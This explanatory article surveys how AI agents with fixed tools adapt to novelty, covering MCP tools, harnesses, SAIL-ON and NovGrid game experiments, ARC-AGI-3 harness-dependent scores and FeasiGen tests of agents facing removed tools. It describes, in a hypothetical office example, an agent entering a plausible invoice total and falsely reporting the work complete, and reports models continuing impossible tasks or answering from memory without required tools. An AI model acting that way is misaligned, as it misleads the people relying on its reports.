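# Adaptation of AI agents with fixed capability sets

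## What a fixed capability set is

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and seeing the result. Most agents in use today are built around a large language model and do work such as fixing software, answering customers or filling in spreadsheets. An agent's capability set is everything it can do at a given moment. It consists of what the model is competent at, the actions and tools the agent may use, and the written procedures it can load. Developers usually settle this set before the agent starts work, and often nobody changes it afterwards. Eventually a task requires something outside the set. What happens then depends on which parts of the set are actually fixed, and "fixed" can refer to several different arrangements.

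### The loop and its formal model

The notion of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent in this original sense as a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The environment takes the action and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats.

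The usual mathematical form of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write it as

$$E=(\mathcal G,\mathcal S,\mathcal A,T,R,\Omega,O,\gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, $\mathcal A$ the set of actions and $\Omega$ the set of observations. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(o'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o'$. $\mathcal G$ is the set of possible goals, $R$ is the feedback on an action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

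"Partially observable" means that the agent gets $o$ and never the whole of $s$. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record and gets back a success message or an error, but cannot see most of the company's systems. The agent therefore has to choose its actions based on its history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,o_t)$, and its policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ is the rule it uses to choose.

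A fixed action space is a finite list,

$$\mathcal A=\{a_1,a_2,\dots,a_k\},$$

with the same $k$ entries from the first task to the last. (Some work in reinforcement learning lets $k$ grow.) Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reproduce a toy case from 1972, a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote as four if-then rules. It can turn the furnace on, turn it off, stop, switch on an electric heater and call for repairs. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat has no action for closing it. It runs the furnace, and if the temperature falls below 32 degrees it calls for repairs, which was a sensible thing to put on the list.

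A fixed capability set can include actions that are available only in some states. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) pairs a navigation task with a small, fixed action space and a web task where the available actions depend on the state. A bigger complication is that actions take arguments. "Send an email" is one entry on the list, but the agent can put any text in the email. So a finite list of action types may still allow an enormous number of different actions.

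### Four layers

For an agent built on a language model, the action list is only one part of the capability set. Gao and colleagues divide such an agent into its model, context (the prompt and memory), tools and architecture (the control flow that connects the other three). The capability set can be divided into nearly the same four layers, each of which can be fixed or open.

The model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine what the model is competent at. Frozen weights do not change while the agent is in use. Changing them requires more training, though not necessarily a lot. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, updates less than 1% of a model's parameters and typically works as well as updating them all.

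Actions and tools form another layer. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a search, a payment or a file conversion. The model only produces a structured request, and the surrounding software carries it out. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools on outside servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In response to a `tools/list` request, a server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. It runs a tool when it receives a `tools/call` request. The list may be empty, change over time or depend on the caller's permissions.

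Stored procedures and memory form another layer. A skill is a stored package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and runs scripts or opens reference files as needed. This layer also includes notes that an agent keeps between sessions.

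The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. Definitions still vary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, defines the harness as everything except the model, while Hugging Face also gives a narrower definition, the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The relevant layer here is the harness's own code, which consists of the loop that calls the model, the stopping rule, the permission checks and the logic that selects what the model sees at each step. Developers can add a tool or a skill without changing this code.

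Each of these layers can be fixed or changed independently of the others. In what Jiang and colleagues call tool adaptation, the model stays frozen and developers improve the search components, memory stores and helper models around it. They report that on retrieval tasks this can match the accuracy of training the agent itself, with far fewer training examples. They also caution that such comparisons come from case studies that may differ in other respects, and that the frozen model's own capabilities limit what better tools can achieve. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a case in which the procedures were the layer that changed. Claude, Anthropic's model, already understood PDF files well but had limited ability to manipulate them, for instance to fill in a form. A skill gave it that ability without changing its weights.

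Even the harness can be the open layer. *Dalek* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, in which every component is a plugin, including the agent loop, and the model can define a new package at runtime. That package exists only in the memory of the running process and disappears on restart. Gao and colleagues would not call such a temporary change self-evolution, because they reserve the term for agents that modify themselves based on their own experience, with a lasting effect on their policy. Lasting self-modification is an old idea. Sumers and colleagues note that Soar, a rule-based architecture of the 1980s, could write new rules into its own long-term memory.

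### Three kinds of novel situation

Novelty is a change in the task or environment that the agent's designers and training did not provide for. It matters when it creates a capability gap, meaning that the task requires a capability that is missing from the agent's set or that the agent cannot use.

The needed capability may be absent, meaning that no action or sequence of actions from $\mathcal A$ leads to the goal. In the sample messages of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call to a tool that the server does not have returns the error "Unknown tool". The specification lists this among the errors that models are less likely to be able to fix, which is unsurprising because the message doesn't indicate what to do instead.

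The capability may have changed even though the action is still on the list under its old name, so $T(s'\mid s,a)$ no longer matches what the agent would expect from its training or the tool's description. For example, a booking service that used to read 03/04 as the third of April now reads it as the fourth of March. This kind of novelty is easy to miss because the call still succeeds.

A capability may also be available but unknown to the agent. The action would work, but nothing in the context or the weights connects it with the task, so the policy gives it a probability near zero. This can happen in ordinary use of MCP. Each tool list comes with a period for which the client may keep a copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If a server adds a tool one minute after the client fetches the list, the agent may see no sign of it for another four minutes, unless the client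 has subscribed to notices of changes.

An absent capability has to come from somewhere else, a changed one has to be tested again, and an overlooked one has to be searched for. The agent often lacks the evidence to tell which of these it needs. For example, an MCP server may leave out of its list any tool that the caller's permissions do not cover, so the agent cannot tell from the list whether a missing tool is restricted or does not exist.

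### Adapting with what is already there

An agent can handle many new situations without extending its capability set, because it can combine the actions it already has. Three tools used over ten steps allow $3^{10}=59{,}049$ different sequences, before counting variation in the arguments. Very small rule sets can also be powerful. Sumers and colleagues give an example in which three rules for rewriting strings, applied in order of priority, divide a number by five and leave the remainder. Such systems, called Markov algorithms, are Turing complete, so with suitable rules they can in principle carry out any computation. A missing action is therefore a capability gap only if the remaining actions cannot do the job together.

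The agent can also learn within its context window, the text that the model takes in at each step. Since the policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ depends on the history, behaviour can change as the history grows, even though the weights stay fixed. If an agent tries to book a flight for a past date, the tool in MCP's own example returns an error stating that the date must be in the future and giving today's date. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct its next call. Once the harness clears the error from the window, the agent will make the same mistake again, unless the memory layer is open and the correction has been saved there.

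### An office agent and an unreadable file

A hypothetical office agent has three tools: `read_pdf`, `edit_spreadsheet` and `send_email`. Its job is to enter the totals of 41 invoices in a spreadsheet and email the sum to the accounts department. Forty of the invoices are PDFs, but the last one is an OpenDocument text file (.odt), which none of the tools can read.

The agent can fail when `read_pdf` returns an error. It stops and reports that it has entered forty invoices and could not open one. This failure is fairly mild, because somebody now knows which file to look at.

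The agent can pretend to have finished, because `edit_spreadsheet` accepts any number and nothing in the action set prevents the agent from entering a plausible total and reporting that the work is complete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome for a similar reason. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the office case, someone would have to open the forty-first invoice to check the total.

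The agent can ask for information, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists among an agent's ordinary choices, alongside continuing, checking progress and stopping. Here it could use `send_email` to ask the supplier for a PDF copy. This is recombination, with a person supplying the missing capability. But people then end up doing the work. Granados makes the same complaint about models with no tools, which list steps for the user to carry out one by one.

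The agent can search for a tool if its harness provides a catalogue and lets it use what it finds. Tool retrieval means searching a catalogue during a task and giving the agent only the tools that seem relevant. A converter from .odt to PDF would solve the problem, but it may come from an author the office has never heard of. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

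Finally, the agent can write a tool if it can run code. An .odt file is a zip archive with the text in an XML file inside, so a short Python script can extract the total. The set grows only if the agent keeps the script as a function it can call again, which is tool creation. DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own actions, works this way. If the agent had a code interpreter from the start, reading the .odt file was arguably already in its set.

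### Why a short list can be a very large set

A code interpreter runs any program the model writes, and a command line, or shell, runs any command the model types, yet each is only one item on a list of permitted tools. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), Terminus-2, the agent distributed with the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, acts only by sending keystrokes to a terminal. It uses this one type of action for all 89 of the benchmark's tasks, which span 16 categories, including security, scientific computing and games. Running on GPT-5.5, it solved 21 of the 36 tasks in a development subset.

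What an agent can do with a tool that runs commands depends on the command it passes as the argument. A command of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters of standard English text encoding, can take $95^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{198}$. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest include commands to download a program, install it or write a new one. The machine, the network and the agent's permissions therefore limit what it can do far more than its list of tools does.

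Most agents in use are in this position. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined five widely used agents and found file and shell access in essentially all of them. Its comparison records only whether the access exists, not how it is restricted. The restriction may be enforced in code or just stated in the prompt. If it is just in the prompt, the set stays fixed only as long as the model complies.

A list of tools can mislead even careful developers about what an agent can do. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which presents a system of agents for scientific research, switched off the tools for web search, browser automation and recognising molecular structures to constrain the action space and make results easier to reproduce. It left Python and a shell switched on. The configuration file also lists a tool for HTML files as disabled, but an agent can still parse an HTML file with a few lines of Python.

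Agents with the same capability set can differ in how well they perform tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) ran several models at default reasoning effort under the same Terminus-2 harness, which let each send any keystroke. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 62.5% of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 57.5%, GLM 5.1 57.0% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 54.0%. Since the models had identical permissions, the spread has to come mostly from their weights. The harness also matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares leaderboard entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that the same model can score differently under different harnesses, in most cases by much more than the reported standard errors. This comparison is observational and doesn't control for all other differences between entries.

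*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) varied the permitted actions instead, testing Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of enterprise work. Agents with only bash, a common shell, outscored agents with a catalogue of specialised tools by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.8 to 7.4 on the other. The bash agents did not detectably improve when they were also given the specialised tools, or when they could keep tools they had written themselves. Presumably the shell already covered most of what the extra tools could do. Both models were strong, and a weaker model might well benefit more from ready-made tools.

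The study's advice is to use bash alone where the code can run in isolation, and to restrict programs to a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. Programs restricted in this way generally scored below bash. An organisation that wants its agent's capability set to be actually fixed has to give up the open shell, and on this evidence it should expect the agent to get less done.

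## Games whose rules change or are never explained

Games are convenient for testing how an agent with a fixed list of actions copes with novelty, because the experimenter controls all the rules. In early experiments, an agent mastered one game, and then the experimenters changed something without telling it. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, agents never receive an explanation of the rules or the goal. In nearly all of these tests, the agent's list always includes the actions it needs, but the agent has to find out what they do.

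### The SAIL-ON programme

Much of the work on changed rules came out of Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in an agent's model of the external world, which makes novelty relative to the agent. For example, a third die is a novelty for a Monopoly player that assumes two dice, but not for one that counts the dice on every roll.

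Researchers in this area divide a good response into three parts. An agent detects a novelty when it notices something has changed, characterises it when it works out what has changed, and accommodates it when it changes its behaviour to do well under the new rules. For example, a Monopoly player might notice that it paid more than expected, work out that hotel rents have doubled, and start building hotels sooner. An agent can do one of these without the others, so the programme's evaluators measured detection and later performance separately.

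*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that came first on most measures in one of the programme's independent evaluations. The agent played against three simple opponents the evaluators had programmed. Each trial lasted 100 games, and the evaluators introduced a single change at one of those games that stayed in force until the trial ended. They kept the list of possible changes secret from the developers.

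The agent looks only one move ahead. A roll of the dice or another player's decision can wreck a longer plan, and the developers could hardly train a large neural network in advance for rules they didn't know. For each possible move, the agent estimates the value of the state that would result:

$$V(s)=M_{\text{assets}}+R_s+R_l+M_{\text{monopoly}}.$$

$M_{\text{assets}}$ is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. $R_s$ is the rent it expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay, given where each player is likely to land. $R_l$ is the same difference over five laps of the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on each property. $M_{\text{monopoly}}$ is the rent it could earn by completing and building up its most promising colour set, halved for each property in the set it doesn't yet own. The agent also rules out any move that would leave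 it with too little cash to survive a bad round.

The agent can adapt because rents, set sizes and dice probabilities are variables in this formula. It reads some from the board and infers others from what happens, for instance by updating its estimate of how often each die face comes up. If hotel rents double, the next calculation uses the doubled rent.

The evaluators used three measures. Pre-novelty win percentage is the share of games the agent wins under the ordinary rules. Detection accuracy is the share of trials in which the agent correctly reports the novelty without an earlier false alarm. Novelty reaction performance is the agent's win rate after the change divided by the baseline agent's win rate before it. A value above 1 means the agent wins more often under the changed rules than the baseline did under the ordinary ones.

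They also sorted the changes into classes. Attribute novelties alter a number such as a rent or the mortgage rate. Representation novelties move properties around the board or between colour sets. Class novelties introduce new kinds of property or new kinds of action. The results for the hardest version of each, with the underlying win rates, were:

| Rules | Novelty detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
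|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Hard attribute novelty | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Hard representation novelty | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| Hard class novelty | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |

With hard representation novelties, the agent detected the change in only about a third of trials but still won more often than under the ordinary rules. It presumably didn't need to notice that the properties had moved, because it takes the layout from the current state. With hard class novelties, the agent detected the change twice as often as its best competitor but won far fewer games, not much above the 25% expected if four players won equally often. A likely explanation is that the formula has a variable for rent but none for a kind of property or action that didn't exist when the developers wrote it.

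These win rates don't measure adaptation alone, since a change may also make the game easier. The agent won 94.4% of its games under medium-difficulty attribute novelties, but the developers didn't know which changes it had faced, so they couldn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of an easier game.

### What happens at the moment of change

The toolkit in *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) changes the rules of a small grid world once, partway through a learning agent's training. The change may alter what the agent's actions do, which a Markov decision process represents with the transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$. The action set $\mathcal A$ stays the same, so the toolkit does not cover agents that gain new actions.

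NovGrid classifies changes by how they affect the best solution. A barrier novelty makes it longer, for instance when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a door that was locked is now open. A delta novelty leaves the length the same but requires something different, such as another key. Shortcuts are the easiest to miss because the old solution still works, so an agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching a key for a door that no longer needs one.

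In their demonstration, the agent had to open a door in a six-by-six grid containing two keys. It trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Then the key that had opened the door stopped working and the other one started to. Balloch and colleagues measured the immediate damage with what they call resilience:

$$\text{resilience}=J_{M'}(\pi_{\text{old}})-J_{M'}(\pi_{\text{random}}),$$

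where $J_{M'}$ is performance in the changed world, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy learned before the change and $\pi_{\text{random}}$ picks actions at random. The agent's resilience was 0.0531. The random agent never earned any reward on this task, so 0.0531 was also all that the old policy was still worth.

After one more episode of learning, performance rose to 0.22. It then took about 300,000 steps to level off at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before the change. The agent had no special means of adapting and just kept learning from its rewards. Resilience excludes even this kind of learning, so an agent with frozen weights and no working memory would have stayed at 0.0531. The result covers only one algorithm and one change, and Balloch and colleagues present it as a lower bound for agents designed to adapt.

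NovPhy, which adds a comparison with people, uses the physics of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. Gamage and colleagues combined eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 templates for changed tasks, each with an unchanged counterpart. In every changed task, the old solution fails and the agent cannot avoid the novelty. They compare this to bowling on a floor that has become slippery, which the ball still has to cross. Detection is trivial because the agent only has to notice that its usual shot no longer works, so the test mainly measures accommodation.

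Human players did far better than all eleven baseline agents, three of which were adaptive learners. Some agents that scored well on the normal tasks did significantly worse once a novelty appeared, and those that could adapt typically took longer than people. But people have years of experience with rolling and falling objects before they play Angry Birds, so some of this gap probably reflects what they already knew.

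### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules from scratch

These agents all knew a game before it changed, whereas agents tested on ARC-AGI-3 start with unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games that its designers tried to make different from existing video games and from one another. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Twenty-five are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition.

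The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click, which can target any of the 4,096 cells. The prompt describes the task as a game that the agent should win, but doesn't define winning. The agent must explore, form a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The model's weights don't change during play, so all learning has to happen in context.

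The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

Squaring punishes waste. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level. (The formula as printed also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, although the accompanying text puts the maximum at 115%.) The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

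$$E=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

so later levels count for more. Suppose an agent finishes three levels out of five, using twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Every $S_l$ is 0.25 and the game score is $(1+2+3)\times 0.25/15=10\%$. At the human baseline it would have scored 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Thinking between moves costs nothing on this measure.

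The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The average tester scored well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

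At the launch in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the paper. In July the ARC Prize Foundation's page on Claude Opus 5 reported 30.16%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from results the foundation released on 4 December.

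The set of game actions was no larger in December than in March, so most of the improvement presumably came from the models. They may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on many similar games, which would make the test games less novel. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives reasons to suspect that the second explanation applies to the foundation's earlier puzzle benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own mapping from numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark.

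For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to limit this by making the private games unlike the public ones and keeping public-set scores off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trains on. Its page on Astra gives no evidence of training on lookalike games, and I wouldn't assume there was any. Still, six months is long enough for developers to have noticed a new benchmark.

### Two harnesses, one model

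ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day for the same model on the same games. The scores differed because of the harness, specifically what it let the model remember.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets it use the memory features its developer built. With this harness, Astra's private reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and the software compacts a conversation that gets too long instead of dropping the oldest part. ARC Prize doesn't see the private reasoning.

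OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when it examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit allows at most 42 frames, while the human baseline for one level of a public game is around 50 actions. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

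OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an even larger gap. They cover six settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
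| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra thinking helps a great deal under the Standard harness (although "none" oddly beats "low") but makes almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Much of the thinking in the Standard harness may go into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The gap also suggests that retained reasoning can't fully explain the adapter's advantage, since there should be little reasoning to retain at the "none" setting. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

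TNW also corrects a comparison it had published. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### How much of this is the model's own adaptation?

The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives a good reason to distrust high scores that depend on a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that such a harness contains its designers' understanding of particular games, which doesn't transfer. Scores on the public games are even weaker evidence. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, run by ARC Prize, lists a self-reported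 score of 100% from July, and the foundation has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar criticism of Astra's 99.9%, including that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers and that the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. I think this objection is weaker here, because the features ARC Prize describes preserve and compact a conversation and give no hints about the games. Other companies can also have their own adapters. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

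General memory isn't clearly separate from game-specific help, though. The Duke harness also worked largely by managing memory, since it let the model search its own history with Python code. The foundation predicted in its paper that developers would build the most general ideas from such harnesses into their own products, where outside testers couldn't tell them apart from the model itself. The Provider Adapter makes some of these built-in features visible.

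Both 62.7% and 99.9% therefore describe a model together with a memory system. The higher figure is more relevant for predicting how an Astra agent will do in OpenAI's own products, because those products retain reasoning and use compaction. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is reasonable, but the Standard harness partly tests whether a model knows what to write down. The gap between models also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the Standard harness and by 2.5 points when each has its adapter. Astra reaches 100% with its adapter, so the games can no longer separate the two models by much.

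The adaptation is still real. ARC Prize's replays show Astra recording what it had learned in its own compact notation, for example "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. In a separate test with a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a route planner, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

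With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won. The comparison favours the model in some respects, because the human testers had no scratch pad and earned $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for using fewer moves. Astra's best Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, compared with about $13 per game attempted by a human tester.

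### Clean feedback and open-ended work

ARC Prize says its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In ARC-AGI-3, every action returns a new picture of the board, nothing moves while the agent is thinking, and it is clear when a level is finished. By contrast, the office agent with the unreadable invoice might never get any sign that it entered the wrong total.

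Some evidence from robotics supports the worry. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports on a November 2026 test in which language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. They had five practice runs per task and then faced unfamiliar room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter, came first with 71.0 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts, but no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. However, the researchers identified grasping as a persistent problem, so these failures are at least partly due to difficulty controlling a hand and don't show that the models misunderstood the task.

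The surrounding software mattered for robots too. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 out of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in 10 out of 10 with modified controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. The median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though ten attempts per condition is a small sample.

I would not use an ARC-AGI-3 score to predict how an agent will handle an office job or a kitchen. But the scores do count against the narrower claim that models with frozen weights can't work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. In the spring of 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 paper said that even the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains". By September, one of them could finish nearly every semi-private game. Training on similar games could weaken this evidence, but only if it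 explains much more of the result than anyone has shown.

The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 build on what the player has already learned, whereas SAIL-ON's evaluators changed a rule that the agent had come to rely on. A model could be excellent at learning a new game and still be slow to notice that an old one has changed. Δτ-Bench is closer to the SAIL-ON test because the agent's catalogue of tools keeps changing.

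Every ARC-AGI-3 game is solvable with the actions it provides, because the foundation rejected any that people couldn't finish. An agent that gets stuck therefore never has to consider whether the task is impossible with its seven or fewer actions.

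## Tasks whose necessary tool has been removed

Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, an agent at work may lack a tool that its task depends on. Unless the agent can get the capability elsewhere, it should stop and say what is missing, or ask someone who can help. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers took tools away, broke them or withheld information, and most models carried on too often. The experiments provide much weaker evidence of how often a cautious agent stops when it could have finished.

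### How FeasiGen makes a task impossible

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) introduced FeasiGen, an automatic method for turning solvable tasks into impossible ones. FeasiGen removes the tools that every observed successful run used, because an agent might still finish the task another way if a tool were removed at random.

It starts from tasks that come with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task $i$ using its tool list $\mathcal T_i$. If $S_i^{(j)}$ is the set of tools that model $j$ used in a successful run, the critical tools $C_i$ and the reduced list $\mathcal T_i'$ are

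$$C_i=\bigcap_{j=1}^{k}S_i^{(j)},\qquad \mathcal T_i'=\mathcal T_i\setminus C_i.$$

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund an order and give the amount in euros. Three made-up runs succeed:

- Run A: `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `convert_currency`
- Run B: `search_orders`, `issue_refund`, `convert_currency`
- Run C: `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `convert_currency`

The runs share `issue_refund` and `convert_currency`, so FeasiGen removes those two. If the list also contains `get_exchange_rate` and `calculator`, then `convert_currency` was never necessary, even though all three runs used it. The task is still impossible, because nothing else can issue a refund. But if the customer had only wanted the conversion, FeasiGen would have labelled a solvable task impossible.

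FeasiGen produced 1,036 tasks from four public datasets: 445 from BFCL, 300 from StableToolBench, 184 from API-Bank and 107 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. Two annotators checked whether any remaining tool could replace the missing one in a sample of 283 tasks, and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the 15 errors, another tool could replace the missing one. In one case, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine.

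Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all the models had solved, but in their evaluation GPT-5.5 solved just 32 of the 165 original τ-bench tasks (19.4%). It's hard to see how 107 tasks passed the filter, unless the earlier runs went much better or used a looser standard of success. The labels still seem sound, since the annotators confirmed 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks in their sample.

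### Which models stop

The system prompt in these tests instructs the model to check whether its tools are sufficient before attempting the task. If a tool is missing, the model should reply only with "STOP" and a brief reason. It must not fill the gap from its own knowledge or with unrelated tools. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the model doesn't stop, $P(\hat y=\text{feasible}\mid y=\text{infeasible})$, where $y$ is the true label and $\hat y$ is the model's decision.

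Five of the nine models give a good idea of the range (all figures are averages over the four datasets):

| Model | Original tasks solved | False continue rate | Tokens when it stops | Tokens when it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
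| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Continuing a task used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The comparison is rough because models may stop more often on tasks where the missing tool is easier to notice.

The models behind these rates were explicitly warned that a tool might be missing. An agent without that warning might well continue more often. The warned models also had to judge the task before starting work, which may be too early for some tasks. On τ-bench, where the agent deals with a customer over several turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the impossible tasks.

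A run counts as continuing, even if the model calls no tools, unless the final response contains the stop signal or an equivalent phrase. When Llama 3.1 405B called no tools, only 63–76% of its runs ended in an explicit refusal. In others it offered partial answers or conditional suggestions, which a user might find harmless or even helpful. The false continue rate therefore includes both failures to notice the missing tool and failures to report it in the required way.

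Some models also appeared to solve impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 such cases by hand and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models may have memorised answers from the public datasets. That's plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how often models answer correctly from memory, because its count of these apparent successes can't be right as described. The count equals the number of false continuations for every model, which would mean that no run that continued failed.

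### Reasoning, planning and needless stopping

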